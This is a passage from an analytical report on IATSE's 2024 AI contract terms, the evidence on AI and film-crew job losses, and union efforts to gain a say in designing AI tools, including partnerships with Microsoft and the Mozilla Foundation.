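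Crews under the Area Standards Agreement got less, because their sideletter doesn't extend the technological-change clauses to them. Both letters include an acknowledgment that employers must negotiate over the impact of AI on employees, if the union asks and "as required by law". American labor law generally separates a business decision from its effects on workers, so a studio may be free to buy an AI system and still have to bargain about severance or reassignment for the people affected. The studio must negotiate in good faith but doesn't have to accept the union's proposals.

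Both sideletters make an exception for trials, in which a studio uses an AI system on a real production, with union crew, mainly to find out whether it works. A trial doesn't count as a technological change under the Basic Agreement, and it doesn't trigger the duty to bargain over impact under the Area Standards Agreement. The AI articles still apply during a trial, so a studio can't use one to escape the rule on prompts. But the letters describe a trial only as "temporary" and set no maximum length, so a studio could plausibly say that it is always testing something, since the software changes every few months.

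### Meetings and training

The AI articles require employers to meet with the union if the International asks. At least twice a year, the two sides are to discuss how the industry uses AI and plans to use it, but only to the extent that this information is already public. Each company must also meet separately with the union every quarter and identify any significant AI technology it uses or intends to use that may affect covered workers. The agenda can include bias, training, effects on jobs, and the safety of robots and self-driving vehicles on set.

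The company meetings are more valuable because the union can learn about a system before crews encounter it, but it may send no more than eight people, and each must sign a confidentiality agreement. Arnold or another representative could learn that a studio plans to automate part of a craft and be unable to warn the members who do that work. The union could still use this information to decide what to propose in 2027 or when to ask for bargaining over impact.

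The parties also agreed that training is the "preferred method" of dealing with the effects of new technology. A joint committee was to design programs to teach people the AI systems used in their current jobs and to prepare them for different jobs under the contracts. It had to meet within 90 days of ratification, which would have been by mid-October 2024. In a column for Local 695, Arnold gave November as the start of the retraining talks with the studios, so the committee may have begun a few weeks late.

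The Basic Agreement's paragraph on paying for AI training is unfinished. It has a bracketed note about a "discussion of funding mechanism" through two industry training funds instead of a funding rule. The note appeared in the July 2024 memorandum for the other contract and was still in the full Basic Agreement when Loeb signed it in November 2025. The parties may have settled the funding elsewhere, but the amount the studios owe isn't in the AI article.

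### What an arbitrator can order

An arbitrator hearing a dispute under the AI articles can't issue an injunction (an order to do or stop doing something) and has no authority to "prohibit or restrict the use of any AI System" or its output. In the storyboard example, the arbitrator could award the artist lost pay, but the studio could keep the generated boards, film from them, and go on using the tool.

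The restriction makes the rule on prompts weaker than it sounds. A studio has a financial reason to break the rule if displacing an artist saves more than it expects to pay in damages, although repeated losses would be embarrassing and might become expensive.

Arbitration is also slow relative to a film production's schedule. Claims under the AI article follow the Basic Agreement's procedure, but the Costume Designers Guild's 2021 agreement gives an idea of the pace. The company has 15 working days to answer a written grievance. The parties then have ten working days to meet and settle, five more to request a conciliation meeting, and up to 20 for that meeting to take place. If the parties use every step, ten weeks can pass before arbitration, and the production may have wrapped before anyone rules. The conciliation committee can decide some disputes if both sides consent, but not those about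 jurisdiction or technological change, which are the most likely kinds of AI dispute.

### The argument over how strong the terms are

The most pointed criticism came from the Art Directors Guild, whose illustrators and designers make the kind of images that AI generators produce. Matthew Cunningham, an industrial designer who worked on *Aquaman*, told TheWrap that the provisions looked as if the employers had written them and the union had signed "without any pushback". Zach Berger, a lead creature designer on the second *Avatar* film, had served on the guild's AI task force and could find none of its proposals in the agreement. Three people who knew about the preparations said the locals' task forces had asked for terms like the writers', but none could say when those requests had disappeared.

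The writers' 2023 contract stops studios from forcing them to use AI. The designers wanted this right most, but IATSE's 2024 contracts don't include it. IATSE had a harder drafting problem than the Writers Guild because its language had to suit script coordinators, grips, sound editors and concept artists. A right to refuse all AI might have made little sense for a sound editor whose noise-reduction software depends on it, but this doesn't explain why the contracts have no narrower right for the crafts whose whole product a generator can imitate.

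Bierman saw the terms more favorably. According to Loeb & Loeb's summary of her comments to IndieWire, she said the agreement restrains the producer and also keeps one employee from displacing another by using the technology. She considered it "thought through" at "a deeper level", apparently compared with what other guilds had negotiated.

She is right that the rule on prompts is unusual. IATSE's rule protects a worker's colleagues, whereas a writer's right to refuse protects the writer who uses it. IATSE also obtained quarterly company meetings, while the directors' 2023 contract provides for two meetings a year with the studios.

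Saunders's objection is more damaging because it concerns the way studios are most likely to save money. Suppose a film once needed ten illustrators for three months and now needs two for three weeks. The producer hires fewer people without dismissing anyone. The Art Directors Guild has no minimum staffing requirement, so it can't argue that the producer was obliged to fill the other eight positions. "The displacement doesn't come from the prompts," Saunders said. About a week before TheWrap published his comments, David Ellison had told reporters that Paramount under his leadership would use AI to "drive production efficiencies".

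Saunders also doubted the comparison with earlier tools. He said each earlier technology had required him to learn a complex system and had expanded his skills, whereas his 11-year-old could type a prompt as well as he could. He underrates what an experienced designer contributes by choosing and correcting the results. But his point is a fair warning about the training committee, because a short course in prompting won't protect someone's job if almost anyone can write prompts.

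The contracts therefore protect the working conditions of people who use AI better than they protect the number of jobs. Cunningham worried that a smaller workforce would mean fewer contributions to the health and pension plans and less bargaining power for the union.

Most members accepted the deal. Artdaily's *Will AI upend white collar work* reported that many welcomed the gains in wages, pensions and safety, and that even those concerned about AI had little desire to strike while the industry was struggling. Minimum pay was to rise by 7%, 4% and 3.5% over the three years. Since members voted on the whole package, the result is weak evidence of what they thought of its AI provisions.

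The Animation Guild began its own talks that August, and members of its committee hoped to improve on the parent union's terms. The resulting contract still allows a producer to require animation workers to use any AI system.

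## What is known about AI and crew jobs

The 2024 contracts bar studios from requiring prompts that displace a covered employee. There is no reliable count of how many crew members AI has displaced. American film and video production lost about 100,000 jobs between October 2022 and February 2026, but most of that loss probably has other causes. The best evidence of harm from AI comes from illustrators and designers, and it is self-reported.

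### Losses that look like displacement

Displacement is the loss of a worker's job or tasks to a technology or to someone using it. Crew members can also lose work for other reasons. A costumer who dressed the extras on a Los Angeles streaming drama for three seasons may not be called back for a fourth because the streaming service canceled the show or moved filming to Vancouver, where a Canadian member of the same union now does the job. Or the producer may have kept filming in Los Angeles and told the hair and makeup crew to look after the costumes too.

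AI has displaced nobody in any of these cases. But if a producer fills crowd scenes with generated people, costumers have fewer extras to dress and lose work to a tool they don't use themselves. Hannan (2026) noted in *AI & the Film Industry* that Kevin O'Leary, an investor on the television show *Shark Tank*, promoted AI extras in October 2025 as a way to save millions of dollars.

The Motion Picture Editors Guild uses the term "scope creep" for asking someone to do work that other departments would normally cover. AI makes this easier, because an assistant editor who can't draw can now produce a storyboard. The assignment also displaces an artist if the production would otherwise have hired one. On a tiny film that could never have paid an artist, the assistant takes on more work but no artist loses any.

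The cause of a job loss affects what the union should ask for. A tax credit may bring a show back from Vancouver, but it does little for a costumer whose extras are computer-generated, and a limit on AI can't help the crew of a canceled show.

### Why job totals cannot separate the causes

The number of crew jobs in the United States is roughly the number of productions, multiplied by the share filmed there, multiplied by the average crew. With invented numbers, a fall in any one of the three can produce the same result:

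| What changes | Productions | Share filmed in the US | Crew on each | US crew jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 90 | 60% | 150 | 8,100 |
| Fewer productions | 60 | 60% | 150 | 5,400 |
| Productions move abroad | 90 | 40% | 150 | 5,400 |
| Smaller crews | 90 | 60% | 100 | 5,400 |

Employment statistics contain only the last column. Even a count of crew sizes would leave some doubt about AI's effect, since crews also shrink when producers make cheaper shows or have fewer people work longer hours.

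AI can also affect the number of productions. The economics writer Politano (2026), in *AI and the Fall? of the Creative Class*, pointed out that films and television are losing viewing time to user-made videos, a growing number of which are made with AI. If a studio makes fewer shows because its audience is watching those videos, AI has contributed to the lost work without taking over any task on a set, and contract rules about prompts could not prevent that loss.

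### The fall since 2022

According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Picture this* (2026), film and video production had 289,100 payroll jobs in October 2022 and 185,200 in February 2026, a fall of 36%. October 2022 is a high starting point because employment had shot up after the pandemic. From February 2020, just before the pandemic, the fall is 24%.

The timing is evidence against AI as the main cause. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022. By April 2023, the month before the writers' strike, production had already lost about 37,000 jobs, more than a third of the total. It lost another 27,000 during 2024 and 14,000 during 2025. AI may account for part of those later losses, but they slowed while image and video generators were improving quickly. The bureau attributed the downward trend since 2023 partly to strikes.

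A single month's job figures provide very little information. Employment in the film and sound recording industries rose by 13,500 jobs in January 2026 and fell by 15,000 in February. *Film and Sound Recording Industries Shed 3,600 Jobs in June* (Manfredi, 2026) reported a loss well within the usual monthly variation. Hannan made a more serious mistake by citing the fall of over 35% in production jobs in a discussion of AI displacement without separating AI from the other causes.

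Politano instead compared the digital arts with in-person entertainment. He found that every part of the digital arts had lost jobs while in-person entertainment was still growing at a healthy pace, and called this perhaps the clearest evidence of AI's influence. The comparison is sensible because AI can generate a video but can't put up a concert stage. But the streaming companies' cutbacks and the rise of social media would also hurt digital work and not live events. Politano acknowledged that these causes are hard to separate, partly because media companies are reluctant to discuss their use of AI.

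The evidence that work has moved abroad is much better. In October 2026 several Hollywood unions released a report they had commissioned on where the major American studios film. According to Labor Heritage Foundation's *Hollywood Unions Warn U.S. Film & TV Production Is On The Brink*, the share of these studios' film cast and crew working on movies shot at least partly in the United States fell from 72% to 43%, and the equivalent share for television fell from 86% to 58%. If the studios' total film workforce had stayed the same size, the number of people working on movies shot at least partly in the country would have fallen by 40%. The shift is too large to dismiss, though the unions have a reason to stress this cause because they want government help to keep production in the United States.

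Relocation doesn't explain everything either, since Luminate (2026), an entertainment data company, found that many production centers outside Los Angeles were struggling too. In the third quarter of 2026, crews in Los Angeles filmed on location for 4,171 days, 4.8% fewer than a year earlier and nearly 29% below the five-year average. Fuster (2026), in *Los Angeles On-Location Filming Drops Again by 4.8% in Q3*, linked the decline to an international fall in production spending, which California's larger tax incentive had only softened.

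The most detailed local study is a Los Angeles County report from November 2026. The county's film and television industry averaged 92,454 payroll jobs in 2025, down 36.3% from its 2022 peak, and the number of businesses fell by 17.2% between 2021 and 2025. Theatrical film production fell by 52% between 2019 and 2025. According to Hall (2026), in *LA Film Industry Faces Crisis*, the report attributes more than three-quarters of that drop to lost market share.

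That finding concerns the number of films, so it doesn't rule out smaller crews on each one. But between 2019 and 2025 the county's film and television jobs fell by 21.3%, much less than its film production. If AI had already shrunk crews drastically, jobs should have fallen faster than production. The comparison is rough, because the job total also includes television and office staff. Streaming held up better than film. The county's share of American streaming series dropped from 34.6% to 23.6%, but the national total grew from 260 to 414, so the county's total rose from about 90 series in 2019 to about 98 in 2025.

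In October 2026, Arnold spoke on a panel at the University of California, Irvine, that began with this history. Media scholars Miranda Banks and Kate Fortmueller had just published *Boom to Bust*, a book on how streaming affected Hollywood workers. They argued that streaming had broken the older ways of paying people before generative AI arrived. "AI didn't land in a vacuum," Banks said, according to the UCI School of Social Ecology.

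Fortmueller added that digital production depends on workers in insecure jobs trying to keep up with impossible schedules. If she is right, some of AI's effect may be shorter deadlines for the people who remain, which a job count would not measure. The actor Ellen Crawford spoke about voice cloning and digital likenesses, and the law professor Jack Lerner about copyright and bargaining. Arnold told the audience that IATSE was monitoring new technologies and making sure crews get training in them. The union will have to monitor crew sizes and hours if it wants to show which losses come from AI.

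### How the 2024 forecast has fared

The most detailed forecast for the industry was CVL Economics' *Future Unscripted* (2024). In late 2023 the consulting firm surveyed 300 executives and managers in six entertainment industries. It predicted that generative AI would disrupt 203,800 American entertainment jobs by 2026, including 118,500 in film, television and animation, or 21.4% of the jobs there.

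Politano's estimate of more than 100,000 lost film and television jobs matches CVL Economics' forecast only by coincidence. The estimate covers four years, including losses from late 2022 and early 2023, before CVL Economics did its survey. It also measures lost jobs, while the forecast measures disrupted ones. The firm counted a job as disrupted if AI affected enough of its tasks for an employer to consolidate, replace or eliminate the job. An illustrator who now spends half the day correcting generated images could hold a disrupted job and still be employed. The forecast also left out freelancers who weren't on a payroll, including some of the people with the least protection.

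Three-quarters of the survey's respondents said generative AI had already helped to eliminate, reduce or consolidate jobs in their division, but only a quarter of the businesses had a generative AI program in place. Some companies may have cut jobs in expectation of the technology, but it seems more likely that many executives answered imprecisely. If so, the survey is a poor basis for a forecast to the nearest few hundred jobs.

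The predictions for particular crafts are more useful because others can check them. About a third of the film and television executives expected displacement among sound editors, 3D modelers and re-recording mixers, who blend a film's final sound. Only 15% expected it among storyboard artists and illustrators. Since then, illustrators and other visual artists have reported heavy losses, while research on sound designers describes demand for help with routine tasks. Nobody has measured the crafts on the same scale, but the executives probably underestimated the risk to storyboard artists and illustrators.

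CVL Economics correctly said that the net effect on jobs would remain unknown for some time. It also co-produced the November 2026 county report, which emphasized lost market share.

### Evidence from the crafts

Asking workers directly avoids some of the problems with job totals. Filmustage, which sells AI software for planning productions, surveyed 1,000 American film workers online in July 2026. Four in ten said they had already lost work or income to AI, including 48% of those under 30 and 28% of those 45 and over. *The Show Must Go On Even When You Can't*, which reports the results, uses them to argue that workers should adopt such tools. It doesn't explain how the company found the respondents or give results by craft. Respondents also may not know whether AI was the reason they lost work, because freelancers who don't get a call rarely learn why.

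**Art department.** *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (Jiang, Taylor and Agnew, 2026) is the strongest study. The researchers surveyed 378 professional visual artists between October 2025 and January 2026, including 218 in the United States and 38 in Canada. They recruited 343 online and asked them for proof of their profession, such as a portfolio. They recruited the other 35 through a professional convention or artists they trusted.

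Of those who answered, 61% said AI had disrupted their employment or business. Ninety percent said it had reduced their opportunities to earn, and 54% said it had reduced their income. A third reported shorter deadlines. One costume designer and illustrator was planning to leave the field because employers were replacing artists with ChatGPT.

But 85% of the artists never used generative AI in their own work, so the harm to many of them must have come from clients, employers or competitors who did. IATSE's rule on prompts wouldn't apply to a client or producer who typed the prompts personally.

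The sample is a poor match for a film's art department. It included tattoo artists and graphic designers, and only 43 respondents belonged to a labor organization. The researchers warned that people with strong negative views of AI may have been more willing to take part, and 92% of respondents strongly disliked the technology. The percentages are therefore probably too high for artists in general, but they show that some people in similar work are experiencing the losses Art Directors Guild members feared in 2024.

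An artist can also lose work just because a client believes AI could do it. *PrevizWhiz* (2026), a study of an AI tool for previsualization (rough animated versions of scenes that help a director plan), includes interviews with people who do this work. One avoided relying on AI partly because clients who knew about it might cut the budget to the cost of one or two people. Another, from a larger production team, had similar concerns.

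For *The limits of disruption* (2026), Narayan, Nairn and colleagues interviewed twelve visual effects artists with credits on Hollywood productions and analyzed 26 news articles from the first half of 2025. Executives in the articles said AI was automating rotoscoping, the slow work of tracing a moving object frame by frame to separate it from its background. Two junior artists in the interviews were still doing it by hand. A senior artist said AI could do about 75% of the job and leave the rest to a person.

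A studio owner told the researchers that AI images had helped win a client's approval, but artists then had to rebuild everything with conventional software, so in that case the tool created work. Twelve interviews can't establish how common this is, and video generators have improved since the period the articles cover. The pandemic, the strikes and the collapse of the effects company Technicolor have also hurt the effects business, according to VFX Voice's *Entering 2026, VFX/Animation Industry Balances Uncertainty and Opportunity* (2026). Employment statistics would count an artist who lost a job when Technicolor failed the same way as one replaced by a generator.

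**Sound.** *An investigation of AI integration in sound designer workflows and experiences* (2026) combined a survey and interviews of sound designers. They rated tools they could control in detail well above programs that generate audio from a written description. They wanted AI to restore damaged recordings, separate mixed sounds and organize sound libraries, so they could spend more time on creative decisions. Employers may have different preferences. These routine tasks are also paid work, often done by the least experienced person on the team. CVL Economics expected entry-level jobs to be the most vulnerable, and warned that losing them would leave fewer people with the experience to fill senior posts later.

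**Editing.** Editors are short of work, but their union's main public remedy in 2026 addressed where the work is done. The Editors Guild's magazine, CineMontage, reported that the guild co-sponsored AB 2319, a California bill to create a tax incentive for post-production, the editing, sound and effects work that follows filming. The bill was on the governor's desk in mid-September, according to *Hollywood editors are hurting. Can a new tax credit change things?* (Guzman-Lopez, 2026). The guild's leaders evidently think many of the missing jobs have moved elsewhere. They may also have considered a tax credit easier to win than a limit on AI.

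**Camera.** Camera crews have no work on shots that a studio generates instead of filming, so days of filming are the nearest measure of AI's effect on their jobs. In Los Angeles, location days for scripted film and television were roughly level in the third quarter of 2026, and television comedies rose from 79 days to 193. These figures show no sign of a sudden shift to generated footage. However, productions with tax incentives made up 40% of the scripted total, twice their share a year earlier, and without the incentives the total might have fallen for reasons unrelated to AI.

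Politano's finding that in-person entertainment is still growing is reassuring for stagehands and concert crews, whose work is mostly physical. But that category includes performers and box-office staff as well as crews. The category could also grow while the more digital stage crafts, such as designing images projected onto a set, lose jobs.

### What studios have done with AI

Netflix has been the most open about using AI in its productions. In 2025 its co-chief executive Ted Sarandos said that the Argentine series *The Eternaut* contained the first finished footage made with generative AI in a Netflix original, which showed a building collapsing in Buenos Aires. According to the trade outlet IBC, he said the show's budget wouldn't have covered the sequence without AI. If so, AI displaced nobody, because the sequence wouldn't otherwise have been made. However, a human crew might have made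 a smaller sequence instead, and a studio executive has little reason to mention that possibility.

In July 2026, Netflix reported making 17 minutes of a documentary twice as fast and at half the cost, according to Fortune's *Netflix made 17 minutes of a documentary twice as fast* (2026). Those figures don't show how many people worked on the footage. If wages were most of the original budget, Netflix probably paid for much less labor, but if the savings came mainly from travel or archive fees, the crew may have been almost the same size.

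In March 2026 Netflix also bought InterPositive, actor Ben Affleck's film technology company, reportedly for up to $600 million. Affleck's team had filmed its own training data on a soundstage to teach the model how cinematographers and directors work. Affleck wrote on Netflix's site that the purpose was to protect human creativity. *Netflix Acquires Ben Affleck-Founded AI Moviemaking Business* (Palmeri, 2026) reported that the software adjusts color, creates visual effects and reframes shots. Colorists, effects artists and editors do this work now. Sarandos said in July that it was still "early days" for the results.

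Palmeri also named Disney and Paramount Skydance among the studios adopting AI. A studio's adoption of a tool doesn't show how much its crews use it. In McKinsey's *What AI could mean for film and TV production*, several executives said that AI output was not yet good enough to cause meaningful disruption, and that much of it fell short of the standard for premium productions. That judgment could be outdated within a few model releases.

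Measuring AI's effect on crews would require a studio to publish the hours each department worked on a production that used AI and on a similar one that didn't. Studios already have most of this information in their payroll records. Arnold could ask for it in the quarterly company meetings, although the confidentiality agreements would limit how the union could use it.

### The editors' reporting form

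The Motion Picture Editors Guild collects its own evidence through an online form, which it tells members to file the first time they use an AI system or any other new tool on each project. Members must give their department, the type of tool and the name of the program. They can choose whether to name the production, the employer and themselves.

The form lists examples, such as image generators for placeholder shots or storyboards, to help members recognize the tools. The Motion Picture Editors Guild has added more programs to its list since May 2026, including ScreenplayIQ and ScriptSense.

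The most useful question for studying displacement is whether new technology has led to scope creep. If assistant editors on six shows at the same studio all reported that producers had asked them to generate storyboards, the guild could alert the Art Directors Guild, look for artists who lost work, and take the examples into bargaining. That many reports would suggest a practice rather than a misunderstanding. The guild already tells members that an employer can't give them another classification's work just because AI makes it possible. It bases this on a generous reading of the rule about prompts, which applies only if someone is actually displaced.

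The reports are much less useful for estimating how common AI is. Suppose the guild receives 40 reports in March and 120 in September. Use of AI may have tripled, or a newsletter may have reminded members that the form exists. The guild can't tell which without knowing how many productions used no AI, and members have no reason to report those. Anonymous reports from three assistants on one show may also look like three separate cases.

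Members who are angry about a tool are also more likely to fill in the form than those who find it handy. Someone who uses AI secretly won't report it, and nearly half of Filmustage's respondents said they had passed off AI-generated work as their own. The worst gap is in data on displacement, because an editor who never got the job has no project to report on.

The guild tells members that anything "cloud-based" or with a "credit system" is most likely generative AI. This may inflate the numbers, because plenty of ordinary software for storing and reviewing footage runs in the cloud, and a cautious member could report it as generative AI.

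The guild could fix much of this by choosing productions at random and asking everyone in their editing departments the same questions, including people who used no AI. It would also need staffing numbers and hours from comparable earlier productions. The union may be able to collect this data through its planned research with the Mozilla Foundation. Until then, the form is best used to flag possible problems, with a union representative checking each serious report.

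### Whether cheaper production creates work

The argument for AI is that lower costs will let people make films and shows that were too expensive before, and that these will need crews. The producer Woods wrote in *Hollywood's AI debate risks forgetting great stories still matter* (2026) that AI could bring stories to the screen that might otherwise never get there. A California production company that uses AI believes it could help Hollywood recover, according to KYMA's *Production studio in Southern California embraces AI* (2026). In one of the articles that Narayan and colleagues analyzed, Christopher Nichols of the software company Chaos expected "fewer artists per project but more projects in general".

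Nichols admits that crews will shrink, which makes this version the easiest to test. If AI cuts the average crew by 20%, the number of productions must rise by 25% to keep the same number of people employed. If crews shrink by half, the number of productions must double. The extra productions also have to hire similar workers in the same places. A hundred new films that each employ two people at computers would create little work for grips.

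In a small encouraging sign for Los Angeles, the county's share of wide-release American films that cost less than $20 million was 8.3% in the three years to 2021 and rose to 12.3% over the next four. This was the only budget category in which its share grew. Adam Fowler of CVL Economics said lower-budget and digital formats use "the same crews, stages and suppliers" as the rest of the industry. But a larger share doesn't necessarily mean more films, and the figures don't connect the gain with AI.

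The streaming boom shows that more production can create many jobs. The number of American streaming series rose from 260 in 2019 to 539 in 2022, and production employment peaked that year. But streaming companies were spending heavily to win subscribers, so the boom is evidence of what happens when studios spend more. AI's supporters need to show that jobs also increase when each production costs less.

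Netflix, which projects about $20 billion in content spending, could provide a test of whether cheaper production helps crews. If it keeps that budget, halves the cost of some productions and uses the savings to commission more, crews could benefit, as long as a similar share of the money goes to their wages rather than to software or stars. If Netflix makes the same number of shows and keeps the savings, crews will lose work.

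## Workers' say in building AI tools, and training to use them

Arnold wants crew members to take part in deciding which tasks an AI tool does and how easily a person can correct it. Developers have usually made those decisions by the time a crew encounters the tool, though a contract can still limit how a studio uses it.

### Four degrees of say

Unions and companies often use the word "voice" for very different amounts of influence. Suppose a studio plans to introduce a program that designs a scene's lighting from a digital model of the set. The lighting crew could have any of four levels of influence.

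| Degree of say | What the crew can do | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Being informed | Learn that the program is coming and prepare for it | The studio |
| Being consulted | Warn the studio that the program puts lamps where the camera crew needs to stand | The studio, after listening |
| Bargaining over use | Negotiate rules, such as who operates the program and at what rate of pay | Both sides, since a rule needs their agreement |
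| Helping to design | Work with the developers while they can still change what the program does | The developer, unless an agreement gives the crew a share in the decision |

IATSE already has some of the first three, through its company meetings, the right to consultation and the contract talks. Helping to design a tool comes earlier than any of them, but it can also give workers the least power, because a developer can ignore a technician's suggestion, while a studio that breaks a negotiated rule may face a grievance. But bargaining can't do much about a program whose design leaves the technician nothing to do except approve the result.

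In IATSE's notice, Arnold called for workers to have a "meaningful voice" in how tools are developed as well as how they are used. At the Irvine panel, she also spoke about keeping a place at the bargaining table on how productions use automated tools on set, according to the UCI School of Social Ecology. She didn't explain in the notice who would choose the crew members who help design tools, who would pay them for their time, or whether they could block a feature. Without some power to block features, they would only be consulted, by a software company instead of a studio.

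### The argument for co-design

Co-design means that the people who will use a tool design it together with its developers. The case for it in film and television depends on three premises:

1. Crews know things about the work that developers lack.
2. Tools built with that knowledge assist workers more than they replace them.
3. A union can obtain a place in development.

Arnold hasn't made the argument in this form, but her proposal depends on all three being true. The second matters most to members, because if it is false they would be helping to automate their own jobs.

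### What crews know

Holtgrewe said in her statement to the Senate that IATSE's members had developed many of the industry's tools and techniques. The cameraman Garrett Brown is one example of an inventor who came from the set. In the 1970s he invented the Steadicam, a harness that keeps a moving camera steady. He knew from experience that a handheld camera shakes and that laying track for a wheeled one takes time and limits where it can go.

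Particle's *Kathleen Kennedy Questions AI’s Place in Filmmaking at Runway Summit* reports that Kennedy, the producer who ran Lucasfilm until January 2026, told a conference held by the AI company Runway that 3D-printed props on a recent set broke after a few takes. She treated this as an argument for skilled prop makers. A prop maker knows that an actor will drop a prop and that it has to last for many takes, so copying its shape isn't enough. The story is secondhand and concerns printing, not AI, but a developer who has never worked on a set could easily make a similar mistake.

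But developers can get this knowledge without a union. Ben Affleck's company InterPositive did so by filming on a soundstage, and another company could hire a retired lighting technician as a consultant. A model trained on thousands of finished films may also learn much of what editors do without anyone explaining it.

Crews know things that developers need. For example, a model can't learn from finished films why an editor abandoned an earlier cut, because those films contain only the choices that worked. A company that wants to learn about one craft can hire someone from it, but the union's knowledge is hardest to replace when a tool affects several departments. IATSE could bring together a costumer, a sound mixer and a grip, and find out that a tool that saves time for one of them makes work for the other two.

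### Whether co-designed tools assist or replace

*Dear Upstairs Neighbors*, a six-minute animated short from 2026, is a useful test because artists and engineers built its tools together. Rushfield's account of the process (2026, *First Look*) appeared in a document by a group that Kennedy had convened. The director, Connie He, worked with about 45 people, including Google DeepMind researchers and animators who had worked at Pixar and DreamWorks.

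The artists first made paintings by hand to establish the film's look. The team then fine-tuned small custom models on those paintings. Animators made rough animation to give the models the movement and structure of each shot, and the models generated the finished images. When a result looked wrong, the artists painted over it, retrained the model and tried again.

The artists set the style, supplied the movement and judged every result, which is much closer to assistance than typing a description and accepting whatever comes back. But the group acknowledged that no frame in the film was hand-drawn. A conventional production would have paid people to draw or render those frames. The number of artists on the film is a poor guide to how many a studio would hire, because a technology company supported it and the account doesn't compare the size of its crew with that of a similar short made without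 AI.

A tool can also assist one worker by replacing another. If a program lets one illustrator do the work of three, the one who keeps the job may like it, and developers who consult only that illustrator will hear that the tool is helpful. Sound designers who want AI to take over routine tasks may be asking developers to automate an assistant's job. A union that took part in co-design would therefore need to send assistants as well as heads of department.

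A further risk of sharing know-how is that a model trained on a painter's work can keep producing pictures in that style after the painter has left the production. On a sequel, the studio might need new paintings only for the new characters. Production workers already worry that studios have an incentive to use AI to replace them rather than give it to them as a tool, according to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy. They could see a co-design workshop as a request to train their replacements.

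Refusing to share would give crews only limited protection, because a company can pay other people for the same knowledge. Agreeing on terms before the work starts would be better. The union could ask that studios get artists' consent before reusing a model trained on their work, pay them for each reuse, and employ a minimum number of artists on any production that uses it. None of these terms are in the 2024 AI articles, so the union would have to negotiate them.

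The second premise is therefore the weakest of the three. Co-design can give workers better control over a tool, but the employer who buys it still decides how many workers to hire.

### Getting into the room

IATSE bargains with employers, and most companies that make AI software don't employ its members, so the union can't file a grievance against them for ignoring a costumer's advice.

The union has more leverage when a studio builds its own tools. Axios' *Hollywood reframes AI as infrastructure, not replacement* (2026) reported that Netflix, Peacock and Prime Video were already building AI into production and what viewers see. Netflix bought InterPositive and employs crews under the union's contracts. As part of a wider deal, the union could offer such a company something in return for a role in developing its tools.

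Albert Cheng, who leads AI Studios at Amazon MGM Studios, favors what he calls a "creator in the loop" model, in which people keep making the decisions while AI is used throughout production. This sounds compatible with Arnold's proposal, but it protects crews only if some of those creators are below-the-line workers. Otherwise, a studio could meet the standard by keeping a director in charge of an AI system that has taken over the art department's work.

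Studios and technology firms may well refuse to share the final decision, since they bear the cost if a product fails. They could still have reasons to consult crews. A bad feature is cheaper to fix before release, and a crew that finds a program useless will go back to doing the job by hand. These reasons support asking workers for advice, but not giving them a veto.

### The AFL-CIO's partnership with Microsoft

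The AFL-CIO, the federation to which IATSE belongs, announced a partnership with Microsoft, a large AI developer, in December 2023. People's World's *Early victory on the AI front* reported that Loeb welcomed the agreement as a blueprint and looked forward to taking part. He said its goals closely matched his union's AI principles, including continuous education for affected workers, joint work on policy and skills, and direct feedback from workers.

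The feedback was the part of the partnership closest to co-design. Microsoft said the partners had set up a way for labor leaders and workers to share their experiences with the company's AI developers. At the launch, AFL-CIO president Liz Shuler called the partnership "a co-creation process", according to SHRM, an association for human resources professionals. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, was more careful, saying he couldn't promise that AI wouldn't displace some jobs and that the key was to use it to make jobs better.

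A way to send in comments counts as consultation with a developer under the four degrees, rather than co-creation, because Microsoft decides what to do with the comments. Workers would have helped to design a product only if the company changed it in response.

The partnership led to further contact, including an AI summit for unions at Microsoft, which GeekWire covered under a headline about unions finally getting "a foot in the door". The summit was a modest result, showing that unions had access to Microsoft but not that they had influenced a product. GeekWire also pointed out that unions had yet to gain a hold among Microsoft's core engineering staff in the United States. Most of the engineers who receive workers' feedback therefore have no union that could help them press for changes based on it.

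Microsoft and the AFL-CIO could make the results much easier to judge by publishing workers' suggestions and what the developers did about each. IATSE could ask for the same record in any partnership of its own.

A union can also distribute a finished product instead of helping to develop one. In October 2026 the Writers Guild of America East made a deal with Cloak, a company whose software scrambles a document so that most AI models can't read it but people can. Members get the software free, and non-members who register a script with the guild can add it for $10, according to *Writers Guild East Inks Deal With AI-Shielding Software Company* (Phillips, 2026).

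The guild didn't have to persuade an AI company to change anything, and its members got something they could use at once. Cloak defeats most models today, but it will have to be kept up to date because it may not defeat newer ones. The approach also suits writers better than most crews, because writers send out their scripts as documents, while much of a grip's or a hair stylist's work never exists as a file that software could protect.

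### The agreement with the Mozilla Foundation

IATSE and the Mozilla Foundation announced their partnership on December 4, 2026. According to IATSE, they will study how AI affects jobs, crafts, working conditions, privacy and creative work. They will also develop and apply "practical approaches" that strengthen human agency, transparency, accountability, fairness and safety. The union contributes its members' experience of the work, and the foundation its expertise in public-interest technology.

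Arnold said entertainment workers understand both the potential of a new technology and the consequences of introducing it without their input. She wants the partnership to bring their knowledge into the public debate, "create worker-centric technologies" and hold technology companies accountable. The second aim is the closest thing in the announcement to a promise of co-design.

The foundation's reasons have more to do with corporate power. Bhorat said nobody should want a few Silicon Valley companies to control "both our imagination and our labor" by deciding what gets made and who gets paid to make it. Enforceable corporate accountability is already one of the foundation's aims for AI.

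The partnership also changes whom the foundation works with in Hollywood. Mozilla Foundation's *Imaginative Intelligences* describes five half-day sessions on creativity and AI that the foundation held with the Berggruen Institute in early 2025. The 91 participants included filmmakers, producers, animators, performers, composers, technologists and academics. They did blindfolded listening exercises, made physical models of their ideas, and contributed to eight rules for AI. The organizers concluded that creative people wanted AI rebuilt around human purpose, and that most artists felt unrepresented in debates about technology.

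Those participants were a poor sample of film crews. The Mozilla Foundation reported that 97% of those it surveyed had adopted AI, while most visual artists in Jiang and colleagues' survey never used generative AI. The questions may have differed, but the gap is too wide to assume the two groups want the same things from developers. Through IATSE, the foundation can reach costumers, grips and projectionists who would probably never have come to a workshop on creative purpose.

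Much of the partnership is still undefined, which is normal for an agreement made public this week. The two organizations haven't announced a budget or timetable. They haven't named a tool they intend to build, the crafts they will study first, or any studio or AI company that has agreed to take part. They promised more details as the work develops.

The absence of studios and AI companies from the partnership matters most. The Mozilla Foundation can do research and perhaps build a prototype, but it doesn't make the programs that studios buy for their crews. Even if it and the union designed an excellent storyboard tool that kept artists in control, a producer could still choose a cheaper one that didn't. The partnership may therefore help the union more with evidence than with software. A careful study of hours and crew sizes would be useful in bargaining even if no developer adopted a worker's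 design.

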